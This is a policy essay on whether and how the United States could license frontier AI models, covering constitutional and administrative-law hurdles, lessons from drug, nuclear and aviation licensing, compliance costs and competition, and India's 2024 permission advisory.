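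Two years later, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* ended *Chevron* deference. For 40 years, when a statute was ambiguous, judges had accepted any reasonable interpretation by the agency that administered it. Now they must decide for themselves what the statute means. Suppose Congress required permits for "dangerous AI systems" and the agency applied the phrase to a small model that Larkspur had distilled from L-3. The agency would now win only if the judge thought its reading was the best one, whereas before 2024 a reasonable reading would have been enough.

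Mark and Scher have no doubt that the major questions doctrine would apply to AI permits, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They find no existing law that would satisfy the doctrine. Under its statute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology can write standards but not enforce them. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023 to require reports on large models, exists to secure supplies for national defense, and model weights are hardly a scarce supply, since anyone who has them can copy them.

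Smith, by contrast, considered the Commerce Department as a possible licensing agency because of its new reporting role under that act. He also considered the Department of Energy and a new agency. He compared their expertise but didn't examine whether either department already had the power to require a license. The two works are compatible, because Congress could give the job to Commerce, but only Mark and Scher make clear that Congress would have to pass a law first.

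A later ruling strengthens their point. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that an economic emergency law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not allow him to impose tariffs. Presidents therefore can't rely on broad statutory wording, even in foreign affairs. The Center for American Progress similarly argues that the 2026 controls on AI releases lack explicit authority from Congress.

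To be safe, the statute itself should prohibit training, publishing or offering access to a covered model without a permit. It should set the first compute threshold, list the dangers that justify refusing a permit, and specify who may change the threshold and on what evidence. Congress can't foresee every new training method, but it can expressly authorize the agency to cover those that produce the same dangers.

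An agency with clear legal authority can still be slow to issue a rule. By Mark and Scher's figures, the White House budget office can take 90 days to review a proposed rule, public comment often takes 60, and a second review can take another 90. These steps add up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. The fastest developers could release about 20 models in that time. The agency might also need a new form for developers to fill in. The steps Mark and Scher list for getting one approved add up to 268 days, though they give the total as 208.

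Smith called speed perhaps the most important attribute of an AI regulator. Mark and Scher want Congress to guarantee speed by exempting permit rules from budget-office review, advance public comment and the law on government forms. An agency can already skip public comment for "good cause", but a court may then strike down the rule. In 2022 a judge struck down the federal mask mandate for travelers partly because health officials had skipped comment without adequate reason.

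Congress could write an exemption into the statute so that courts can't overturn a rule because the agency skipped public comment. But comments also help officials find mistakes, and judges can still overturn a rule that ignores an important part of the problem. Congress could let a rule take effect at once and require the agency to collect comments and revise it within six months.

### Notice, reasons and a neutral decision-maker

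The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and companies can invoke this protection too. Due process ordinarily requires notice, a chance to respond and an impartial decision-maker. To decide how much process is enough, judges weigh what the company stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, and the government's interest, including the cost of extra safeguards.

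A company that has never held a permit has a weaker claim than one that has. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a professor whose one-year contract had expired was not entitled to a hearing, because he had no right to renewal. Mark and Scher therefore recommend permits that expire and a statute that specifies when a developer acquires a right to continue. Larkspur might otherwise claim that right as soon as it had paid for L-3's training.

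The government must usually hold a hearing before it takes away a permit. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be at fault. In emergencies, the hearing can come afterward. The Court has let officials seize spoiled food before hearing from its owner since 1908, so a law could allow the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model if a hearing followed quickly.

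A court can block a government action when officials skip these steps, as happened in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the department's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, according to MeriTalk. The *Anthropic v. DOW Summary Judgment Order* (2026) found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process before acting. Lin also doubted the department's claim that Anthropic was a potential saboteur, since the department had still been pursuing a contract with it. An appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September, so a developer can't be sure of winning such a case.

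Neutrality would be a problem for an industry-run regulator. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a board of independent optometrists could not fairly judge optometrists employed by a competing company, because the board's members stood to gain the company's customers. Larkspur would have the same objection if executives from rival developers voted on L-3. Employees of rival companies should therefore have no vote on individual permits.

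Larkspur could also object if officials refused L-3 but approved a very similar model from a competitor. Under *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), even one person can bring an equal-protection claim for being treated differently without a rational basis. Mark and Scher think such a claim would rarely succeed, but they advise officials to keep records that explain the difference.

### Trade secrets and compensation

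The Fifth Amendment also requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Trade secrets can count as property under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a close precedent because it concerned data a company submitted to get pesticides approved. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto might be owed compensation for the disclosure of data it submitted while the law promised secrecy, but not for data it submitted after the law had warned applicants about disclosure.

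xAI is testing how far this protection extends to AI. It sued over a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubted that a high-level summary would reveal any real secrets. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law, finding xAI's property claim too general to be likely to succeed as written, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*. The judge nevertheless saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could win in the end, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). xAI has appealed. It also argues that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment.

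A permit law can avoid most of this by having developers disclose their secrets to officials rather than to the public. Hattingh suggests that such disclosure could meet some of the public's need for information. The law should also state in advance what officials may publish. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that California weakened its position by applying AB 2013 to models released before the law existed.

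Mark and Scher leave open whether Larkspur could claim compensation if officials refused to let it sell L-3. Older cases suggest it would probably lose. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court let Congress ban the sale of eagle feathers without compensating traders who already owned them, because the traders could keep the feathers. Larkspur could likewise keep L-3 and perhaps use it internally. Physical seizure is different, because in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Court required payment when the government took part of farmers' raisin crops. A law that let officials seize weights should therefore provide for compensation.

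### Which problems are peculiarly American

A licensing law would face fewer free-speech objections in the European Union. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression and the freedom to run a business, but judges ask whether a restriction is proportionate and have no close equivalent of the American presumption against prior restraints. The AI Act already requires some transparency about training data, as Tech Jack Solutions points out, although xAI is challenging a similar requirement in California. The other two objections have European counterparts. EU legislators must settle the essential elements of a law themselves, and the AI Act expressly lets the European Commission change its compute threshold. Companies also have a right to be heard and to receive reasons for decisions.

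China's constitution mentions free speech, but Chinese courts can't strike down a statute as unconstitutional. Paradis notes that Chinese rules ban AI output that damages the national image and require systems to follow "socialist core values". An American court would almost certainly reject such a test because it favors one point of view. Chinese law gives more support to procedural rights. A 2003 statute requires officials who refuse a license to give written reasons and tell the applicant how to appeal. But chatbot approval is officially a filing, not a license, so it is unclear whether a rejected company could rely on that statute.

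## What licensing has done in medicines, nuclear power and aviation

Even if courts upheld a licensing law, it might not make anyone safer. No country has licensed frontier models long enough to show the effects, so supporters and critics argue by analogy with medicines, nuclear reactors and airliners, which the United States has licensed for decades.

### Medicines

An American company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then on growing numbers of people. Before the main trials, the company and the FDA agree on *end points*, the results that will count as success. After the trials, FDA officials judge whether the drug works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

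Congress built this system after disasters. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for infections, after checking only its flavor, appearance and fragrance. *Certified Safe* recounts that the liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze and that more than 100 people died. A 1938 law made companies submit evidence of safety, but under this notice-and-block regime they could sell a drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days.

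Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, nearly reached the American market under that time limit. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the review period, until reports of the birth defects arrived from Europe. In 1962 Congress required manufacturers to prove that a new drug works and to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

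The proof requirement removed many useless products. The FDA reviewed drugs it had cleared on safety alone between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products (31 percent) ineffective. These figures don't show how many lives the law saved, though some patients on a useless drug would have been better off with a different one.

The law probably also kept good drugs off the market. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 after it. But drug research was becoming less productive elsewhere too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If American productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, then the law roughly doubled the research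 cost of a new drug. The comparison is imperfect because Britain began its own safety reviews in the same decade.

Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) put the median cost of developing a drug at $985 million, including failures and the cost of capital. Licensing isn't responsible for all of that, since a careful company would run some trials even if no law required them.

### Faster reviews and drug safety

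In 1983 the FDA took more than three years to review a new drug, according to *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* (2020). A 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) found that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. The earlier trend would have brought them down to 20.4 months, so the fees and deadlines account for about six of the ten months saved.

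Hiring more officials had cut reviews to less than a year by 2017, but it did not shorten the time needed to collect evidence. The whole process, from permission to start human trials to approval, still took about eight years, as it had in 1983.

The fees also made the FDA depend on the companies it regulates. By 2018 the fees covered about 80 percent of the salaries of the staff who review new drugs. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) warns that having to answer to those companies for its budget weakens the agency.

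Faster drug approval can save lives, but it can also expose patients to unsafe drugs sooner. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that earlier access to drugs under the 1992 law and its renewal was worth 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused a loss of no more than about 56,000 life-years.

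The two figures are less comparable than they look. The researchers estimated an economic gain of $18 billion to $31 billion and converted it into life-years, at what works out to $100,000 each, rather than counting patients who lived longer. In a later summary, Philipson put the maximum safety cost at $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, which implies a value of up to about $300,000 per life-year. At that value, the gain shrinks to between 60,000 and 103,000 life-years. The gain from faster review still exceeds the safety cost, but only slightly at the low end.

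Deadlines might also affect the quality of decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studied when the FDA approved drugs and what happened to them afterward. Urgent drugs had a six-month deadline, and the approval rate among those still waiting was about 12 times as high in the sixth month as in the eighth. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later getting the FDA's strictest warning label, and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons.

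Three FDA economists, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, disputed the safety result in *Time Enough for Safety*. They found errors in the data and said the study had left out other obvious influences on drug safety. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Deadlines clearly changed when officials made their decisions, but the evidence that this made drugs more dangerous is disputed. The 90-day limit in S. 5616 could cause a similar rush, because the AI office would lose its chance to object if it missed the deadline.

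In 2025 the FDA began a pilot program to review drugs that served national priorities in one to two months, much faster than before. Peter Stein, a former head of its Office of New Drugs, called that timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists.

Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency has quietly shelved the program. The health department insists that the pilot continues, but McGovern (2026) reported in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the FDA has awarded none of its 22 vouchers since the commissioner who created the program left in May. The FDA is also short of staff and still recovering from a mass departure in 2025, according to Bilodeau (2026) in *The FDA has over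 1k open jobs*. An AI regulator that promised decisions in weeks would need specialists, whom even an established agency has trouble keeping.

### Nuclear power

Utilities traditionally needed two approvals from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or its predecessor, a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating license to run it. Separate permits for training and deploying a model would work in much the same way.

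The risk of this arrangement is that the second permit may come too late or be unusable. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion but closed in 1989 without entering commercial service, after the county refused to take part in an evacuation plan. That year the NRC created a combined license, which settles most questions about the design and the site before construction starts.

Commercial American reactors have a good safety record. The worst accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, melted about half of the core but released little radiation, and no member of the public is confirmed to have died from radiation from any of these reactors. Accidents are too rare to show how much of this record is due to licensing, and operators also improved their training and began inspecting one another's plants after 1979.

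Preventing reactors from being built can also cause deaths if coal plants run instead. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution worldwide since 1971.

Experts disagree about how much licensing raised the cost of nuclear plants. Bernard Cohen, a physicist who favored nuclear power, estimated in 1990 that tighter regulation had quadrupled the real cost of a plant between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. Utilities had to redo finished work when requirements changed, and each delay added interest. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that American reactors finished after Three Mile Island cost nearly three times as much per unit of capacity as those finished before it. That fits Cohen's account, but costs had begun to rise years before the accident. South Korea also licenses its reactors, and its reported costs fell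 as it built similar plants repeatedly, though critics question the data.

Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that indirect costs such as engineering and supervision caused more than half of the American cost increase between 1976 and 1987, and that safety rules explained only part of the growing cost of containment buildings. However, regulators had required some of that engineering and supervision. Licensing probably raised costs substantially, especially when rules changed during construction, but by less than Cohen estimated.

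The combined license didn't prevent delays and cost overruns. Georgia Power's partner company applied for a license for two reactors at Vogtle in 2008 and received it in 2012. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and the project cost around $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion. An unfinished design and the main contractor's bankruptcy caused much of the delay and extra cost.

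New designs also cost a lot before anyone builds them. NuScale spent more than $500 million preparing its small reactor for NRC approval, then lost its first customer in 2023 as the expected price of power rose.

Congress and President Trump have since pushed the NRC to work faster. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 led the NRC to cut its hourly fee for developers of advanced reactors by more than half, to $148. In May 2025 Trump issued an executive order requiring the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. In December 2025 the NRC completed its safety evaluation of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming in 18 months instead of the planned 27. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that officials had rushed the evaluation and left serious questions to be settled at the operating license stage. Only years of operation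 will show whether reviews this fast make reactors less safe.

### Aviation

An airliner needs several approvals. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a *type certificate* once the manufacturer has shown, through calculations, ground tests and test flights, that the design meets federal safety rules. It issues a *production certificate* once the company has shown that its factory and quality checks can turn out aircraft that match the approved design. Each finished aircraft also needs its own *airworthiness certificate*.

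For AI, a type certificate would cover L-3, and a production certificate would cover how Larkspur makes and updates its models. A hash can confirm that two copies of a model are identical, so the production certificate would be more useful for checking whether Larkspur guards its weights, records its training runs and tests every new version. Officials could inspect these practices before L-4 existed, but a well-run process could still produce a dangerous model.

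The FAA says that certifying a new aircraft type usually takes five to nine years. Flying has become far safer over the decades of certification. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) calculated that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. *Certified Safe*, published in 2024, counted only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people.

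Nobody can say how much of the improvement in aviation safety is due to certification, because engines also became more reliable, pilots trained in better simulators, and radar and collision warnings improved. Independent investigators published the causes of crashes, so airlines learned from each other's accidents. An AI regulator that copied only certification would miss much of what made flying safe.

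### Delegation and the 737 MAX

The FAA lets manufacturers do much of the certification work themselves. Selected Boeing employees, paid by Boeing, check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself.

Certification failed in the case of Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. During development, engineers increased how far MCAS could move the tail per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. In 2018 and 2019 two of the aircraft crashed after false sensor readings activated MCAS,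 killing 346 people.

An international review found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over who does delegated work, and required it to review critical design features before delegating work on them.

Delegation can be reasonable because the company's engineers often understand the product best. It becomes dangerous when officials no longer know enough to notice what the company has left out. An AI regulator could let Larkspur run most tests but make the finding itself wherever an error would leave the model unsafe.

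A later accident involved manufacture instead of design. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX because workers had left out four bolts, though nobody died. The FAA limited Boeing to making 38 of the aircraft a month and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. The limit was a penalty harsher than a fine but milder than a shutdown. An AI regulator could limit how many customers a developer served until the developer fixed its monitoring.

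### How far the comparison with AI holds

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has studied the FDA for decades, and Carson Ezell find in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that the agency's method is a weak fit for frontier AI in four areas. The product is hard to define, some of its dangers are too uncertain to be assigned a probability, harm can spread from one system or user to others, and several companies may share the work of building and deploying a model.

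These problems suggest that approval works best when officials can specify what they are approving, experiments can estimate its risks, harm stays fairly contained, and someone clearly controls the product. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval for AI, but they argue that governments could learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests before relying on it.

| Feature | The three licensed industries | Frontier models |
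|---|---|---|
| Stable product | A drug stays the same; operators modify reactors and aircraft under supervision | Weights can stay fixed, but tools and instructions change quickly |
| Agreed tests | Clinical end points, engineering standards, test flights | Some tests of particular skills, few agreed pass marks |
| Measurable harm | Good counts of common harms, estimates for rare ones | Some records of misuse, no reliable odds of catastrophe |
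| Visible factories | Inspectors can visit plants and count products | Data centers are visible, but their work and stolen copies are not |
| Product cycle | Years or decades | Weeks or months |

*Stability* is a smaller obstacle to licensing than it first appears. The AI Now Institute contrasts drugs, which are fixed, with AI systems, which keep changing. But MCAS was also a software change, and the FAA had a procedure for approving such changes, which would have worked better if Boeing had reported this one properly. A regulator can approve one version of L-3 with a stated set of tools, though it would have to handle changes far more often than the FAA does.

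The lack of agreed tests is more serious. A trial can check a drug company's claim that its pill treats a disease, but developers of general-purpose models seldom make such specific claims. The AI Now Institute therefore thinks that FDA-style review is better suited to finished applications, such as a hospital tool built on L-3, and that financial regulation may be a better guide for the underlying model.

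Testing for catastrophic risk is a narrower job, because officials don't need to list every use of L-3 to check whether it can help a beginner make a pathogen. But they do need a pass mark. After the government delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that nobody knew what would make the models "safe enough to release".

Drug trials can't *measure* every harm either. The median approval in 2015–2017 rested on main trials with 816 patients. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, the chance that none of 816 people taking the drug will have it is

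0.999⁸¹⁶ ≈ 0.44

The FDA finds many harms only after a drug is on sale, when the agency has less power. It approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 because the drug raised the risk of heart attacks.

Nuclear regulators face a problem closer to AI's, because they can't measure how often reactors melt down by testing them. Instead, they combine the measured failure rates of pumps, valves and operators into an estimate for the whole plant. A government study in 1975 put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. American plants had run for only about 500 reactor-years when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. If the estimate were right, the chance of a meltdown by then would have been about 2.5 percent. The accident could have been bad luck, but the estimate was probably too low. AI researchers know much less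 about how a model's parts fail, so a similar calculation for L-3 would be less reliable.

*Visibility* matters because licensing works only if officials can find people who operate without a license. Someone who steals the blueprints for an airliner still has to build it, which nobody can do secretly, whereas a stolen copy of L-3 works as well as the original. Security therefore matters more to an AI regulator than to the FDA or the FAA.

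The difference in *speed* may be the hardest to overcome. A ten-month review adds about a tenth to the eight years a drug spends between its first human trial and approval. If a rival's better model will replace L-3 after six months on sale, a 90-day review lasts half as long as L-3's time on the market. Officials could reduce the delay by starting their review during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, since AI development also runs from design through an expensive prototype to testing. That would help more with large new models than with frequent updates.

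### Starting before the science is settled

Supporters of licensing reply that it began in all of these industries before the science was mature. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* compares frontier AI to medicine in the time of Clark Stanley, who was fined $20 after federal chemists tested his "snake oil" in 1916 and found it was mostly mineral oil. The 1938 drug law came a decade before the first well-known modern randomized trial. British officials certified the Comet, the first jet airliner, before engineers properly understood how repeated pressurization weakens metal, and two Comets broke up in 1954.

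Licensing can even push companies to develop the missing science. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until the FDA gave companies a reason to find out. A developer that can't sell its model without good evidence would have a strong reason to pay for better tests.

History supports this reply, but the early rules demanded little. The first federal drug law, in 1906, concerned labels. Congress required proof of safety in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Each step followed a scandal or disaster, and the later rules were stronger partly because people had died under the earlier ones. If an AI disaster could be much larger than the sulfanilamide poisonings, waiting for one is a terrible way to learn what the rules should require. But a strict system designed without that experience is more likely to test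 for the wrong things.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make models safe and secure, while officials closely supervise how developers carry them out. Regulators would urgently build expertise and turn the principles into detailed rules as safety practices matured. The approach suits a young field, but it would leave officials with wide discretion, and American courts expect licensing officials to apply clear standards. At first, it would therefore be safer to use broad principles to guide inspections than to refuse a release.

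## Costs, competition and developers outside the regulator's reach

AI models go out of date quickly, so the cost of a permit depends heavily on how long the decision takes. Applying is also a greater burden for a small developer than for a large one, because much of the work is the same for both.

### What one application might cost

Published estimates of compliance costs vary widely. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of the total cost of an AI system. That figure originated in a study for the European Commission, which used the example of a high-risk system costing €170,000, made by a company that had done no compliance work before. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost at 0.07 to 1.34 percent of total investment for general-purpose models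 trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, and it worked from a draft of the Act. The two estimates are still compatible, because the same paperwork makes up a much smaller share of the total when the system is more expensive.

California officially estimated that programmers would need 240 to 360 hours to adapt a company's systems to the state's rules on automated decisions. At $91.14 an hour, that comes to between $21,874 and $32,810 per business in the first year, according to AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*.

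None of these figures is for a permit, so any estimate of a permit's cost has to rest on assumptions. Suppose Larkspur and a startup called Alder need the same permit. At $2 per chip-hour, L-3's 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations cost about $167 million. Alder has 30 employees and has spent $14 million on a run of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which ControlAI would require a training license. IFP, a Washington think tank, uses $350,000 as the full yearly cost of a technical employee at the government's testing center. The table uses the same figure throughout, although private developers often pay more.

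| Item | Assumption | Larkspur | Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Four specialists for a year | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |
| Outside testing | A guess | $1 million | $1 million |
| Fee | 184 government reviewers, 149 applications a year | $0.43 million | $0.43 million |
| Total | | $2.83 million | $2.83 million |
| Share of computing cost | | 1.7 percent | 20 percent |

The fee is about a third of the earlier estimate of $1.2 million, which assumed that each reviewer would cost $1 million a year. Even if Alder needed only half as much staff, testing and fees as Larkspur, its share would still be about six times Larkspur's.

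If L-3 would bring in $800 million a year and running it would use up half of that, a 90-day delay would cost Larkspur about $99 million, or $1.1 million a day. Three days of delay would cost more than the whole application. The 90-day loss would fall to about $25 million if an older model kept three quarters of the income coming in.

Alder would lose less money but might not survive the wait, because it has no older model to sell. It would have to raise about $2.6 million before its first sale to cover 90 days of payroll, at $350,000 per employee a year. A regulator could therefore help large developers most by deciding quickly, but small ones also need a simpler application.

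AI may make some of this work cheaper. LawAI (2026) suggests "automatability triggers", clauses under which a rule takes effect only once AI tools can do the compliance work. These would suit routine documentation but would be less suitable for permits meant to prevent catastrophe, because the starting date would depend on the cost of compliance rather than on how dangerous the models had become.

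### Whether permits protect the leading companies

Critics of licensing argue that fixed costs like these keep newcomers out, and that the leading companies know it. OpenAI's history illustrates the first point. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), training GPT-3 cost about $2.1 million and training GPT-4 about $41 million. A $2.83 million application would have cost more than training GPT-3 and added 7 percent to the cost of GPT-4. It would add only 0.3 percent to a $1 billion training run, roughly what Amodei predicted frontier models would cost in 2024. But a newcomer that has to raise $1 billion for training is unlikely to be deterred by the price of a permit.

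In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) collect evidence from other licensed fields. One study found that new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies. A 2015 White House report found that licensing an occupation reduces employment in it and lowers the wages of similar unlicensed workers. But when states began licensing some health care jobs, the quality of service improved.

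The closest evidence from software comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that took effect in 2018. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared afterwards and that the number of new apps fell by half. This is only a rough guide to what licensing would do, because the law required no permit and some of the lost apps may have misused people's data.

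The second part of the argument, that incumbents want licenses for their own benefit, was stronger in 2023, when OpenAI and Microsoft asked for licensing. Microsoft wanted it to cover data centers as well as models. IBM opposed licensing because it would favor large, well-funded companies, though IBM also had a commercial interest in open models. Google preferred to rely on existing regulators instead of a new AI agency.

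Since then OpenAI has turned against official approval of releases, and Anthropic's draft bill would make the government go to court. CSIS reports that New York's legislature dropped another proposed burden, mandatory outside evaluation, from its bill after fierce opposition, and that California's legislature added a similar requirement to its bill in July 2025 and then removed it. If large developers expected a permit requirement to shut out their rivals, more of them would presumably still be asking for one. This weakens the accusation that they wanted permits for that reason, but a requirement could still protect companies from competition even if they never wanted it.

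### Exempting small developers

The usual reply is that a high threshold would exempt nearly everyone. Alder would need no permit under a law that applied only above $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, and all of them could easily afford a few million dollars per application.

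This is a good answer for startups as long as the threshold stays high, but a fixed compute threshold falls further behind the frontier as developers train with more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a count of 30 models above 10²⁵ operations, six of which had appeared in two months. At that rate, requiring a permit above 10²⁵ operations would bring in 36 applications a year, many of them for models well behind the frontier.

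A threshold based on size can also miss an important developer. Guha and colleagues point to a 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, which would have required an operating license only from platforms with many users and high sales. OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so it would not have needed a license until after the launch.

Companies just below the revenue threshold would have a reason to stop growing. If a developer with $490 million in revenue had to hire a compliance department as soon as it earned $500 million, it might prefer to sell itself to a larger company. Legislators could ease the transition by giving newly covered developers a year's notice and a shorter first application.

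### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, propose applying the law to companies rather than models. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research into general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open what the company would have to do, which could range from only disclosing its risks to facing supervision as strict as a nuclear plant's.

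One reason for the change is that lawyers would struggle to define training computation. If a model learns from text that another model wrote, lawmakers must decide whether to count the computation used to write it. If a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, they must decide whether to count the repeated work twice. And if L-3 invents a design that makes a much smaller model equally capable, they must decide whether the smaller model needs a permit because of its origin. Two states could decide differently, making the same model legal in only one of them.

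Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many dangers come from how a company is run. Larkspur might let a foreign spy steal a training method, or hire an engineer who sabotages its security systems, and neither mistake would show up in a test of L-3. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure of internal controls can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a pill seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

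Under their approach, Larkspur would report any new abilities or dangerous tendencies in its systems at regular intervals and before major decisions. It would no longer matter whether lawyers considered an updated L-3 a new model.

An obvious objection is that Larkspur could divide its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers, officials would easily spot an attempt to do this. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far below the threshold. They concede they have no very good answer for those companies, and suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. But they argue that new kinds of danger would probably appear first at the leading companies, which would therefore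 still need special rules.

If officials found that only L-3 was dangerous, they would hesitate to revoke Larkspur's license because doing so would also shut down all of its harmless products. The FRONTIER Act selects developers mainly by revenue and spending, but avoids this problem by letting officials issue emergency orders against a single model. This combination seems better than targeting only companies or only models.

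### Whether agencies could carry out the rules

Guha and colleagues ask whether officials could make any of these systems work. They distinguish two kinds of failure. A rule may not reduce the harm it is meant to prevent, or it may reduce that harm while damaging another goal, such as competition or openness. They find problems with all four common types of regulation:

| Type of rule | Technical difficulty | Difficulty for the agency | Conflict with other goals |
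|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Some of the information may be impossible to collect | Officials need experts to check it | It may burden some developers more than others |
| Registration | The criteria may not match the risk | Too many filings, evasion, overlapping agencies | It may hinder independent researchers |
| Licensing | A general model has no single use to test for | Reviewing applications, monitoring, catching evaders | It may protect incumbents and hide flaws from outsiders |
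| Auditing | Auditors lack uniform criteria | Auditors may lose their independence | It is effective but expensive |

They still suggest steps governments could take, including running supervised trials of new systems before creating licenses, so that officials and developers can learn what to test. They also note that the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, which shows that an agency can license AI with a narrow purpose.

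Their skepticism about catastrophic risk has held up less well. They compared ChatGPT's advice on starting a pandemic with Wikipedia's and found it substantially similar, so they doubted that restricting language models would achieve much. Anthropic's 2025 trial on weapons planning has since found a large benefit from AI, though Active Site's laboratory trial did not. Officials can therefore no longer assume that a model adds nothing to published sources.

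Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that setting up an agency and its criteria would take months, if not years. This delay is a strong objection to a license that takes effect immediately, but it is also a reason to begin hiring and writing tests before Congress decides whether to require a license.

### India's permission rule of March 2024

India tried a permit rule without any of that preparation. On March 1, 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling internet platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. About a week earlier, officials had objected to an answer from Google's Gemini about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

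All language models make mistakes, so "unreliable" could cover every one of them. The advisory included no test for a model to pass, no deadline for a decision and no way to appeal. It was also unclear whether an advisory could legally require a permit. On March 4 a minister wrote on social media that the rule was aimed at large platforms and not at startups, but the text did not exempt startups. *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation* (2024), a researcher's blog post from the same day, called prior approval for everything "massively onerous" and argued that rules should favor new entrants over incumbents.

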